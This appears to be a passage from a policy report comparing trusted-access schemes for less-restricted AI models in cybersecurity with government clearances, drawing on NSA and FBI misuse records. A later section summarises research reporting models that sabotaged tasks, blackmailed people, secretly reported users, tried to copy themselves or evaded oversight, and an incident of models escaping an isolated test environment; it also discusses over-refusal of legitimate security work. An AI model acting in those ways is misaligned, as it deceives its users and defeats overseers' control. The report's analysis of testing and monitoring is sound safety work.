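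An organisation's administrator has to submit its application, which covers the organisation's security expertise, its planned work and the accounts it will use. OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about what evidence is sufficient, but says it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A talented beginner may struggle to meet that last criterion, which an established security company can easily satisfy. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee admission.

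Approval for Daybreak Blue was designed to remove the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests, but it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Approval for Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The last row of the table gives the results for the GPT-5.6 generation, and the other rows show the rules in force by late 2026.

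| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |
| Advanced requests completed in August | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

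Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself refused nearly all of them, so only retraining it made a difference. The figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The test has limits because OpenAI wrote it, chose requests at the difficult end, and counted whether the model responded rather than whether the answer worked. Blue probably helps much more with everyday work such as analysing malware, but OpenAI didn't publish a number for that.

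One example in the same announcement is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome cookies. A penetration tester might use it to show a client what data a thief could take from a lost laptop, but a thief might also use it to steal that data. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while the ordinary model declined with or without the filters.

The retrained model does worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. It scored lower on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes producing shorter reports. Sol also did better on a harder test of developing exploits within the standard number of steps. It would make sense for a researcher with access to both to use Sol first and switch to the retrained model when Sol refuses a request.

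OpenAI has been more cautious with its newest models. An individual approved for Blue gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as any other customer. OpenAI delayed an earlier Astra model in August after safety tests found that the model had reached critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That may be why only organisations with Red have had the looser settings on Astra. OpenAI says it is working to bring them to Blue.

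Under the two companies' rules, independent researchers get more limited access than security firms. Suppose someone working alone has found a flaw in a popular home router and wants a complete exploit to convince the manufacturer. Anthropic lets individuals confirm that flaws are real but reserves exploit development for organisations. OpenAI would offer Blue, but in the company's test GPT-5.6 with Blue refused almost every advanced request. The researcher's identity can be verified easily enough, but there is no employer to supervise the work and answer for it, an assurance much like the one the CDC provided for its staff.

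### Government users of OpenAI's programme

Government bodies apply to OpenAI through a separate form and accept additional terms. As of August, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* limits them to authorised defensive work for an approved government mission or for protected infrastructure. Contractors may use the access for that mission but not for their other business. The terms forbid offensive operations, which Claude Gov's policy allows.

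A cyber officer with a Top Secret clearance could therefore have less freedom under this programme than on a classified network, even with a similar model. The addendum sets no clearance requirement, and a town's IT department could in principle qualify if OpenAI approved its mission.

### Monitoring and losing access

Both companies can monitor most of this use because the models run on connected commercial services. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse and, by default, to allow human review of what its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support such review, so most Bedrock customers can't join through it. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work, so Anthropic retains no records from some of the organisations using its loosest settings, which weakens any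 later investigation.

OpenAI doesn't automatically exempt its members from data retention. A project with an exemption needs an additional safety system before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI accepts requests to that model only from approved internet addresses. At both levels, the looser behaviour is off until an administrator enables it, and in the newer products users also turn it on for individual requests. This prevents an approved company from accidentally giving every employee a less restricted model.

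Members may not pass their access on. OpenAI bans them from using it in products for customers, and Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. Anthropic will approve a service in which a member firm's staff operate Claude and give the client a finished report, but it doesn't yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all of its workspaces lose the looser settings until the number comes down. OpenAI can suspend a member without a refund, and an individual who turns off the required account security loses approval and has to repeat the identity check. A customer that misuses OpenAI's programme must also cover the company's resulting liabilities to third parties, without the usual contractual cap,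 unless the customer is a public body legally barred from agreeing to this.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many members it has expelled or how often it catches approved users doing something forbidden. A low number of expulsions could mean either that the checks are effective or that the monitoring misses misuse.

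### What researchers complain about

Most complaints concern refusals. Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models during 2026. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content (2026)*, an account by a red-teamer, describes running into Claude's new blocks in April. The writer objects that blocked testers fall behind because AI agents greatly speed up legitimate research and testing.

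Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was supposed to be OpenAI's permissive version, kept refusing their requests. It completed 57.3% of the requests in the company's advanced test. OpenAI changed the model partly in response to the complaints, and the successor completed 95.0%. Anthropic mostly offers a way to report wrongly blocked requests. In the reply that Fintable reproduced, it invited the member to submit a form and said the reports help it refine its safeguards. Anthropic chose to err towards blocking when it launched Fable 5. Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told Axios that the model might refuse some legitimate security work.

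Approval can quickly remove blocks for people with an established record. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) in the morning, and Anthropic admitted them to its programme within three hours. The researcher thought the block had been correct, since the system had no way to verify who was asking, and suspected that their published research and named discoveries had secured the approval. Researchers without a public record might wait longer or not be approved.

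Another applicant described being turned down in a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The applicant worked in security for a large company and said Anthropic had approved them instantly. OpenAI's outside identity checker, Persona, accepted their documents too, but OpenAI still reported that it couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose. But the account is consistent with OpenAI's published rules, under which support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. By contrast, someone who loses a government clearance can appeal within the agency.

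OpenAI has also admitted to a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. The company apologised for the disruption but didn't say how many accounts were involved or what had gone wrong. The fault had probably let some people in without proper verification, since OpenAI removed their access and required new checks.

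## Misuse by cleared users and unsafe behaviour by models

Part of the argument for giving cleared users a model that refuses less is that they can be trusted, because the government has investigated them, can watch what they do on its networks and can punish them. Little is public about what they ask AI models on classified networks, so the best evidence of misuse comes from older tools. Staff at the NSA and the FBI have long been able to search other people's private communications, and official reviews have counted some of the times they broke the rules.

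### Twelve cases at the NSA

In a September 2013 letter answering a senator's question, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems since the start of 2003. Most involved a spouse, lover or former partner, but in one case a military analyst had searched a country's phone numbers to practise its language.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time from first misuse to discovery |
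|---|---|---|
| Review of search logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same year in the others |
| A polygraph test, or a confession before or during one | 3 | Seven years, two years and unknown |
| The employee's own report in other circumstances | 2 | Within the same year |
| The NSA's compliance office | 1 | About a year |
| A woman's suspicion that an employee was listening to her calls | 1 | About five years |
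| Unexplained | 1 | Unknown |

The analyst caught by a log review after four days had searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. All the misuse that log reviews found dates from 2005 or later, so the agency may have become better at checking. Repeat vetting also uncovered some cases, but slowly. Vetting now relies more on automated checks of criminal and financial records, which probably wouldn't have found those cases.

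The letter can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse because it doesn't include the number of people who used the systems or the number of searches they ran. It also leaves out anyone the agency never caught.

In one case of misuse, a cleared employee looked up his foreign girlfriend's number and then tried to look up his own home number, but the system blocked the second search because it concerned an American.

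### FBI searches before and after the rules changed

The FBI's record includes the totals needed to calculate rates of misuse. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without a separate court order for each target. FBI staff may search this collection for an American's name or email address if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

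*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) reports that Justice Department lawyers saw improper searches increase from about 2016. FBI staff searched for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, and one set of searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. McBrien (2023) reported that a surveillance court put the number of improper uses at 278,000 in an opinion it wrote in April 2022 and unsealed in May 2023, almost three years after the protests.

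Many of these searches were mistakes made in the course of work. Some staff misunderstood the legal standard. Others didn't know they were searching the collection, because until 2021 the software included it by default. Staff could also submit a long list of names at once, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

The FBI then changed the default, required a lawyer's approval for large batches and retrained its staff. Its internal auditors found that 96% of searches complied after these reforms, up from about 82% before, according to an announcement carried by HSToday.

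Other official figures vary much more. ODNI's *Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) gives an FBI incident rate of 36.59% for June to November 2019, 0.82% for the next six months and 3.22% for June to November 2021. In that last period the government reported more than 80,000 improper searches, all from earlier periods, largely because one review had looked specifically at batches.

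The rates depend heavily on which offices the auditors visit and whether they happen to find a batch of errors. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) notes that the rate was 5.29% between December 2023 and May 2024, mostly because one analyst had misunderstood the rules. It would have been 1.61% without that analyst's errors.

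In April 2024 Congress required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before any search for an American, and required the Justice Department to audit every such search afterwards. The FBI's own auditors also check these searches.

### Working through the FBI's error rate

The most complete count covers the year after that law took effect. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that FBI staff had labelled as concerning Americans and found that 127 (1.4%) broke a rule.

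Fifty-nine of the 127 searches met the legal standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because nobody had obtained a lawyer's approval. The other 68 (0.75%) did not meet the legal standard. Of these, 37 resulted from typing errors and 13 were too broad, mostly because the user forgot to apply a filter. In the remaining 18 (0.2%), the user did not have enough facts to justify the search.

The rate per person is higher. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched the Section 702 collection that year. If a different employee had made each of the 127 improper searches, between 5% and 8.5% of users would have broken a rule. The true share is probably lower, since at least one person made several.

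These figures suggest that cleared staff will make mistakes with a powerful tool even under close supervision, and that a low error rate can still mean many mistakes. If users sent an AI model a million prompts about Americans and 0.2% had no proper basis, 2,000 prompts would be improper.

But the rate is a poor forecast of how people will use AI. FBI staff usually needed a lawyer's approval and a written reason for each search, and they knew auditors would check it. An agency can hardly require this for every question to a chatbot, so the error rate for prompts could be much higher. It could also be lower, because users often only want help with a document they already have. The audit counted broken rules, so it didn't measure how often a vetted person would deliberately ask for something harmful.

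Even the 1.4% leaves out some searches. Around August 2024, Justice Department lawyers noticed a filter in the FBI's software that let users pick out people who had been in contact with a surveillance target. They decided that each use of the filter was a new search, but the software had kept no record of these searches. They thought most, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper records.

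The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that this gap means the improvement can't be taken at face value. It cites press reports that the surveillance court found a similar tool still in use in 2026, with others like it at the NSA and CIA. The government has not released the court's opinion. Laperruque's *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) accuses the government of breaking the law to conceal misconduct, and EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain the opinion.

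The strict rules may also have deterred legitimate searches. FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in the year to November 2023 to 5,518 a year later, then rose to 7,413. Several officials worried that staff were avoiding searches they ought to make, and some employees called the penalties "FISA jail". None of the users the inspector general interviewed admitted to being reluctant themselves. If the officials are right, close auditing can prevent legitimate work, much as a model does when it refuses a legitimate request.

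### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began sharing Top Secret intelligence with a group on the social media site Discord in 2022. The leak became public only in April 2023, after the documents had spread to other sites. The FBI arrested Teixeira, then 21, that month.

The Air Force inspector general's report, as quoted by The Daily Beast, found that members of Teixeira's unit knew about "as many as four separate instances of his questionable activity". *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) describes their intentional failure to report these concerns as a primary contributing factor. Investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew about the leaks (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the report suggested that earlier action could have shortened the disclosures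 by several months (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*).

The Teixeira case doesn't give a useful rate of leaking among the more than two million people with access to classified information, because nobody knows how many other leakers went undetected. It is more informative about how monitoring fails. Colleagues saw that Teixeira was looking for intelligence he had no reason to read, but the information didn't reach people who would have stopped him.

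An AI model that could search the same network would have made his reading much faster. He could have asked each morning for a summary of new reporting on Ukraine, the sort of request a model for intelligence analysts should answer. Fewer refusals would have made little difference. A better safeguard would be to let the model retrieve only the documents each user is entitled to see.

### Monitoring users on classified networks

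Federal policy has required agencies to monitor user activity on all classified networks since 2012 (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, 2026). Monitoring software can record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy the files a person opens, so it could also capture prompts typed into a chatbot.

Recording a prompt is much easier than judging whether it is proper. A security officer can set an alert for someone who copies 5,000 files at night, but writing a rule that separates proper questions about an American from improper ones is harder. Claude Gov's risk scores show that at least one monitor examines prompts specifically, and OpenAI's cleared researchers may also review some prompts.

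The FBI's filter software recorded a user's original search but not the further searches made inside the results. Logs of AI model use could have a much larger gap of this kind. A user might type one sentence, after which the model searches six databases, opens 200 documents and writes a report. If the log contained only that sentence, it would miss most of what happened, but a complete log might be too long for anyone to read.

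### The case for trusting cleared users

A cleared user on a classified network faces much stronger controls than a member of the public using a chatbot. Someone who misuses a public model will often lose only their account, and can open another under a false name. On a classified network, the agency knows who the user is and can take away their access, job and clearance. Leaking classified documents can also lead to prison, and a federal judge sentenced Jack Teixeira to 15 years for it.

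Military discipline can also be quick and severe. The man who looked up his former girlfriend on his first day was demoted, lost half his pay for two months and got 45 days of extra duty. At the FBI, anyone involved in an improper search immediately loses access to the raw surveillance data while the bureau investigates, according to ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

Cleared users may also have legal authority to do things that would be crimes for anyone else. A public model has good reason to refuse to help a stranger break into a foreign computer network, but a military cyber officer may have orders to do so, in an operation that lawyers have reviewed and for which commanders are accountable. In that case, a refusal protects nobody and may delay lawful work.

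This is a strong argument for removing refusals that only make sense for the public. It is a weaker argument for reducing every kind of safeguard for cleared users, because punishment has been less certain than it sounds. Seven of the NSA's 12 offenders resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. At least six cases went to the Justice Department, but none appears to have led to charges, according to CNN's *NSA*.

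Discipline also works best against people who break their agency's rules for their own purposes. It is much less effective when the agency has misunderstood the law or a superior gives an improper order. The FBI employees who searched for protesters were using an official system at work, and an officer following orders could do the same thing faster with a model that does as it is told.

The FBI's improvement is better evidence for controls on the system than for vetting, because its staff had passed background investigations both before and after the reforms. The reforms changed the software's default setting, the approvals, the training and the audits. The software now also blocks users who say that a search is only for evidence of a crime, because the law forbids nearly all such searches. Agencies evidently put technical limits on their own cleared staff. They base these limits on the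 rules for the particular job, whereas developers base a public model's refusals on guesses about users they don't know.

### When the model acts against instructions

Vetting users does not stop a model from acting in ways that neither its user nor its developer intended, a problem researchers call misalignment. It matters more as agencies let models use software and take actions as well as answer questions.

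Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the advocacy group AI Policy Network, want the government to treat such models as potential insider threats. The government defines an insider threat as someone who has authorised access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. A model on a Secret network has authorised access, and the definition doesn't require bad intentions, so an agency needn't decide whether a model can have them. A model that mistakenly copied a Secret paragraph into an unclassified summary could do as much damage as a clerk who made the same mistake.

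Most of the government's existing rules, however, refer to "a person" or "personnel". An agency could follow them perfectly and never check its models.

The memorandum cites laboratory tests in which models sabotaged tasks, blackmailed people, secretly reported information to outsiders, or tried to copy themselves elsewhere or evade oversight. Pistillo and colleagues concede that models that do this in artificial tests won't necessarily do it in ordinary use, although they cite occasional odd incidents there too. In many of the experiments, researchers had given the model a goal that conflicted with what its overseers wanted. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, an earlier Apollo memorandum (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), cites preliminary evidence of similar behaviour without such a goal.

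Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The threat of prison doesn't deter a model. An air gap would make it hard for a model to send secrets to a newspaper, whereas Teixeira could take them home. A fault in a model may also appear in every copy at once, while a disloyal analyst usually acts alone. But testers can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, which they can't do with an analyst.

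Pistillo and Stix point out that a model can also act against a government user because it is following its developer's principles, such as protecting privacy. An open refusal only delays the user. If the model appears to comply but secretly reports the user to the developer, it may disclose classified information to people without clearances. Making a model refuse less often doesn't by itself prevent secret reporting, so testers have to check for hidden actions separately.

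### Proposed tests for national security models

The Pentagon already tests new versions of Claude on realistic work, but a model could answer well in those tests and still misbehave when it has more access or a reason to misbehave. Pistillo and Stix propose testing for this misbehaviour directly. They compare their tests to a background check, because testers look for signs of unreliability but can't prove that a model is trustworthy.

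They want agencies to test models for eight kinds of behaviour, including sabotaging a task, lying about their own actions, gaming a score, secretly reporting information and trying to copy their parameters to another machine. The rest concern attempts to get around human oversight. Separate tests would check whether the surrounding safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve important actions, can contain a model that is assumed to be misaligned.

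Testing would start in a controlled environment. A model that passed would move on to low-stakes, unclassified work such as automating documents, and only later to sensitive tasks. If a monitor flagged something suspicious, testers could recreate the situation in the laboratory and run it thousands of times to see what else the model might have done.

Agencies would decide before testing how many failures they could accept. For a model used in combat, they might accept none. They would also consider the circumstances, since a model that lies unprompted is more worrying than one that lies after testers strongly push it towards a bad goal. Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet set a precise threshold, and that models are getting better at recognising tests. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one.

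They also suggest writing these limits into prototype contracts, like the four that the Pentagon signed in 2025. A company whose model failed would not get the larger contract that can follow a prototype. This would give the government a reason to run the tests and the company a reason to care about the results. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it runs such tests itself. Still, independent researchers can't examine a model that a company builds only for classified work, so the agency's own testing may be the only outside check on that model.

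Testing would continue after deployment. Pistillo and colleagues recommend monitoring that can report a model's harmful action and block it promptly, and a procedure for revoking the model's access. Claude Gov's monitor, which only records scores, would not meet that standard.

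## Which features could carry over to civilian access

On a classified network, the government supplies most of the controls on users. It investigates them, owns the network, keeps the logs and can punish misuse. A developer that wants to give a hospital or a software company a less restricted model has to supply these controls itself or find someone else who can.

### The arrangements side by side

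| | Claude Gov | OpenAI, classified | Google and xAI, classified | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | People with accounts on agencies' classified networks, and perhaps civilian agencies | Account holders on the Department of War's classified networks, except at intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Account holders on the Department's classified networks | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Individuals and organisations that do security work |
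| Who vets them | The government | The government | The government | Anthropic, with the US government at the highest level | OpenAI and an outside identity checker |
| Which safeguard is loosened | Trained refusals and the usage policy | Contract terms, and perhaps trained refusals | Contract terms, and reportedly Google's filters on request | Safety classifiers for cybersecurity | Filters for Blue, trained refusals as well for Red |
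| Who sees the use | The agency and its contractors, not Anthropic | The Department, and OpenAI's cleared staff to an unknown extent | The Department; the developers' view is unknown | Anthropic, unless the customer has an exemption | OpenAI, with special arrangements for customers whose data it doesn't keep |
| Who can withdraw access | The agency. Anthropic can't switch off a delivered model | The Department. OpenAI says it can terminate for a breach | The Department; the developers' rights are unknown | Anthropic | OpenAI |
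| Penalty for misuse | Loss of access, clearance or job; discipline or prosecution | As for Claude Gov | As for Claude Gov | Loss of access; prosecution if the act is a crime | Loss of access and liability for damage; prosecution if the act is a crime |
| What the public can check | Court findings, based largely on Anthropic's statements | Published extracts and redacted contracts | An official announcement and press reports | The rules, but not how often people break them | The rules and some of OpenAI's own test results |

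In the classified arrangements, the customer agency does the vetting and most of the monitoring. That is a serious weakness if the agency is breaking the rules, but the people judging a user know what that user's job is. In the civilian programmes, one company sells the access, decides who gets it and reviews the flagged prompts. Anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

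### Vetting and sponsorship

The government can consult records that a private company can't easily get, and it keeps checking people after it has cleared them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes similar vetting for AI companies' own staff. Employers would look at finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug use, work history and social media, and would check again when someone's access changed.

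A developer might run such an intrusive check on a few hundred employees who can access its model weights, but it could hardly do so for every hospital engineer and volunteer programmer who wants help with a bug. Many of these engineers and programmers would refuse, and some would use an open-weight model instead.

Private vetting is also less reliable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of controls for AI developers, acknowledges that such vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries. Partly for that reason, it recommends that two authorised people approve the most sensitive operations. A civilian scheme could borrow this rule. If a tester at a power company wanted a working exploit, a named colleague would have to approve the request before the model answered. This would stop one dishonest employee, or a thief with one password, but not a criminal gang posing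 as a company.

Sponsorship carries over much more easily. A federal agency sponsors someone for a clearance because a particular job requires it, so somebody has already decided the work is necessary and will supervise it. An employer outside government can do the same, and both companies' programmes already rely on employers for their highest levels of access.

This leaves out independent researchers. A software foundation or a company that runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) could sponsor them. The sponsor would confirm a researcher's record and answer for their conduct. To give the sponsor a reason to be careful, the developer might let it sponsor fewer people after a case of misuse.

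### A controlled environment and independent logs

An air gap protects secrets but also blocks the developer's access, so it would not suit a civilian scheme that depends on the developer's monitoring. Outside government, it usually makes more sense to isolate the software being tested than to isolate the model. A hospital, for example, could give the model a copy of its software with invented patient records, on a machine that cannot connect to the live system.

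Anthropic already asks organisations at its two higher levels to use devices they control and accounts on their own domain, and to limit outgoing connections. These measures are far cheaper than a secure room but offer less assurance, because the organisation only has to attest that it has them.

Even a specialist AI company can fail to isolate its models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated, reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. A hospital with two security staff shouldn't assume it would do better, so its test machine should hold no passwords that work anywhere else.

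Logging by someone other than the developer is the feature civilian schemes most clearly lack. On a classified network, the agency can keep the logs, and an inspector general may be able to examine them. In the verified-access programmes, the developer usually keeps the logs for the service it sells.

Two new products change who holds the data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store it in cloud infrastructure that they control. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing monitors for risky activity on behalf of customers whose data the company processes and then discards (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*). Both should reassure a hospital worried about confidentiality, but neither provides an independent check. With Anthropic's product, the customer holds the evidence about itself, and with OpenAI's, there may be little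 evidence left to examine.

An auditor or cloud provider could instead keep a sealed copy of the log, which neither the developer nor the customer could alter, and open it after a complaint. The log would have to include what the model did as well as what the user typed. This seems technically feasible, but it costs money and adds another place from which the data could leak. Neither company has much reason to offer it unless customers ask for it or the law requires it.

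### Usage terms and penalties

Government customers need tailored usage policies because some of their lawful work, such as breaking into a foreign network, would be a crime for anyone else. Most civilian defenders don't need them, because Anthropic's public policy already permits security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. The owner's consent takes the place of an agency's legal authority. When a defender is blocked, the cause is usually a classifier or a trained refusal, so Anthropic adjusts the classifiers for approved civilians without changing the policy. It has a similar programme for the life sciences.

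An "any lawful use" term would be a poor choice for civilian access. A private customer would be the first to judge whether its own conduct was lawful, without the inspectors who can sometimes review a government department's decisions. The developer might discover only after the damage was done that it disagreed with the customer's judgment.

Civilian users also face legal penalties. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer commits a crime whether or not a developer approved their account. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting computer crimes committed with AI, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

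Civilian testers, however, face no equivalent of losing a clearance. A tester who uses the hospital's approval to do paid work for a consenting client has broken the developer's rules but probably no law, and can look for another job right away. American prosecutors may be unable to reach foreign members at all. Professional bodies could fill part of this gap by suspending a tester's certificate, which would hurt the tester more than losing an account. The penalty also has to be likely. None of the NSA's 12 known offenders appears to have faced charges, although the agency knew who they were.

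### Approving each new model

The Department of War tests each new Claude model and can keep the old one if it dislikes the results. A hospital using a hosted service can keep an old version only until the developer retires it. OpenAI, for example, will remove the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. The hospital could still run a smaller test of its own, by keeping fifty old security reports with known answers and running them through each new model before staff rely on it.

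Developers already reconsider approved users' access when they release a new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. This protects the public from a model whose abilities are still uncertain, but it doesn't show whether the model does the hospital's work well.

The June executive order added a federal stage. Under its voluntary framework, developers give the government access to the most capable models for 30 days before release, according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, a law firm's summary. The order disclaims mandatory licensing. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026) describes a classified benchmark that measures models' hacking abilities and identifies which models the framework covers. The NSA has a leading role in the testing, and one of its top officials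 wants access to all models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

A benchmark of this kind can show that a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but checking whether the looser version works as intended for approved users would take something closer to the Department's tests on realistic tasks. A shared testing body for hospitals, or for water companies, could run those tests once on behalf of hundreds of organisations that can't afford to run them alone.

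### A hospital engineer's request

Suppose a security engineer with no clearance works at a private hospital and gets an automated warning about a flaw in the appointment software, which the hospital's own programmers wrote. The warning may be a false alarm, and taking the system down would disrupt the clinics, so the engineer wants a model's help to check whether the flaw is real.

Claude Gov's terms exclude the request regardless of its content, because the hospital isn't a national security agency and its engineer has no account on a classified network. A clearance wouldn't help, even at a military hospital, if the appointment software ran on an unclassified network.

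The known usage policy doesn't seem to forbid owners from testing their own systems, since the Pentagon's version allows even offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic said only that Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified material, and hospital code isn't classified, so the model might refuse even if the engineer had access to it.

OpenAI's classified agreement would also exclude the engineer, since it covers the Department of War's use and the hospital isn't a party to it. For a Department employee with similar software on a classified network, the task would be lawful and far from any of OpenAI's red lines, so the safety stack should allow it. Whether the model would answer depends on how OpenAI trained it, which is unclear from the dispute over "minimal refusal rates". If a classifier flagged the prompt, one of OpenAI's cleared researchers might review it.

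In a verified-access programme, the engineer has a realistic chance of getting help within a week. The engineer can try the public model first, because Anthropic says ordinary users can already review code, sort security alerts and fix known problems. If Claude blocks the engineer from confirming the flaw, the hospital can apply for Defense Access, which covers this kind of work.

One of the hospital's account administrators must submit the application. Besides the usual identity checks, the hospital must attest that staff sign in with more than a password and that, at least every seven days, it replaces the keys its software uses to reach Claude. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require a sign-in method that resists phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide on the application within two days.

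On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the administrator can then give the looser version only to the security team. On the smaller Team plan, every user gets it, including a receptionist with an account. Anthropic may have a person review flagged prompts, which is another reason to use invented patient records.

OpenAI's route is similar. An administrator applies for Daybreak Blue, which covers sorting reported flaws and checking repairs, and the engineer may then have to turn on the looser behaviour for the request. If either model refuses because the test has begun to look like building an attack, the hospital would need the next level of access. It probably has no red team of its own, and in that case Anthropic advises that the outside testing firm apply.

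This process depends at various points on the hospital's size, legal identity and ownership of the software, but never on the engineer's loyalty to the United States. A hospital in Manchester could follow much the same steps, although the export order in June showed how suddenly the US government can bar foreigners from doing so.

Confirming the flaw may also be easier than deciding how to respond to it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, note that hospitals have to keep their systems running all day, so patching every flaw is disruptive and often unnecessary. The engineer might do better to block one function until the weekend. A model that is good at finding flaws can't necessarily identify which clinic can manage without that function.

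### Proposals to give defenders a head start

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's memo is one of several proposals for "differential access", which means deciding who can use models with strong hacking skills so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They argue that company programmes don't go far enough, partly because defenders need more than access. Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and many defenders have nobody who could build it into their daily work.

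Under the proposal, the White House would lead a federal strategy. Officials would identify the agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators that most need frontier models, then negotiate access with developers, including access to cheaper models. The government would also use AI to repair software written for its own use, which Project Glasswing's members have little reason to examine.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anything. They want the government to fund both tools that a water company or hospital can use and engineers to install them. Their best example is UPGRADE, a federal health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building a digital replica of a hospital's systems for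 testing, much like the isolated copy that the engineer would need. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also combines trusted access with help in prioritising and fixing flaws.

These proposals are correct that a login alone won't protect a hospital, but they are less convincing as a reason to limit access to a small group in the meantime. When OpenAI widened its programme in April, its researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI still chooses who gets access, since it reviews every application, but it later described a programme of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). That paper warns that limiting access to a small, closed group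 makes the benefits narrow, impossible for others to reproduce and dependent on a company's private choices.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes leaving small teaching models open to everyone and adding identity checks and monitoring only as models become more capable. This is sensible for hosted models, but it does less to contain abilities already available in open-weight models, which anyone can run without a check.

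The head start is short. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. In a British and American government test in July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. But its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and it took over a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, Woodward and Rogoyski report.

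The government now has its own scheme under the June order, which lets it help developers choose "trusted partners" that get the most capable models early to protect critical infrastructure. Whether a partner's staff need clearances isn't public. The White House finished the framework in August but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that companies found the process confusing.

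### Should clearance holders go first?

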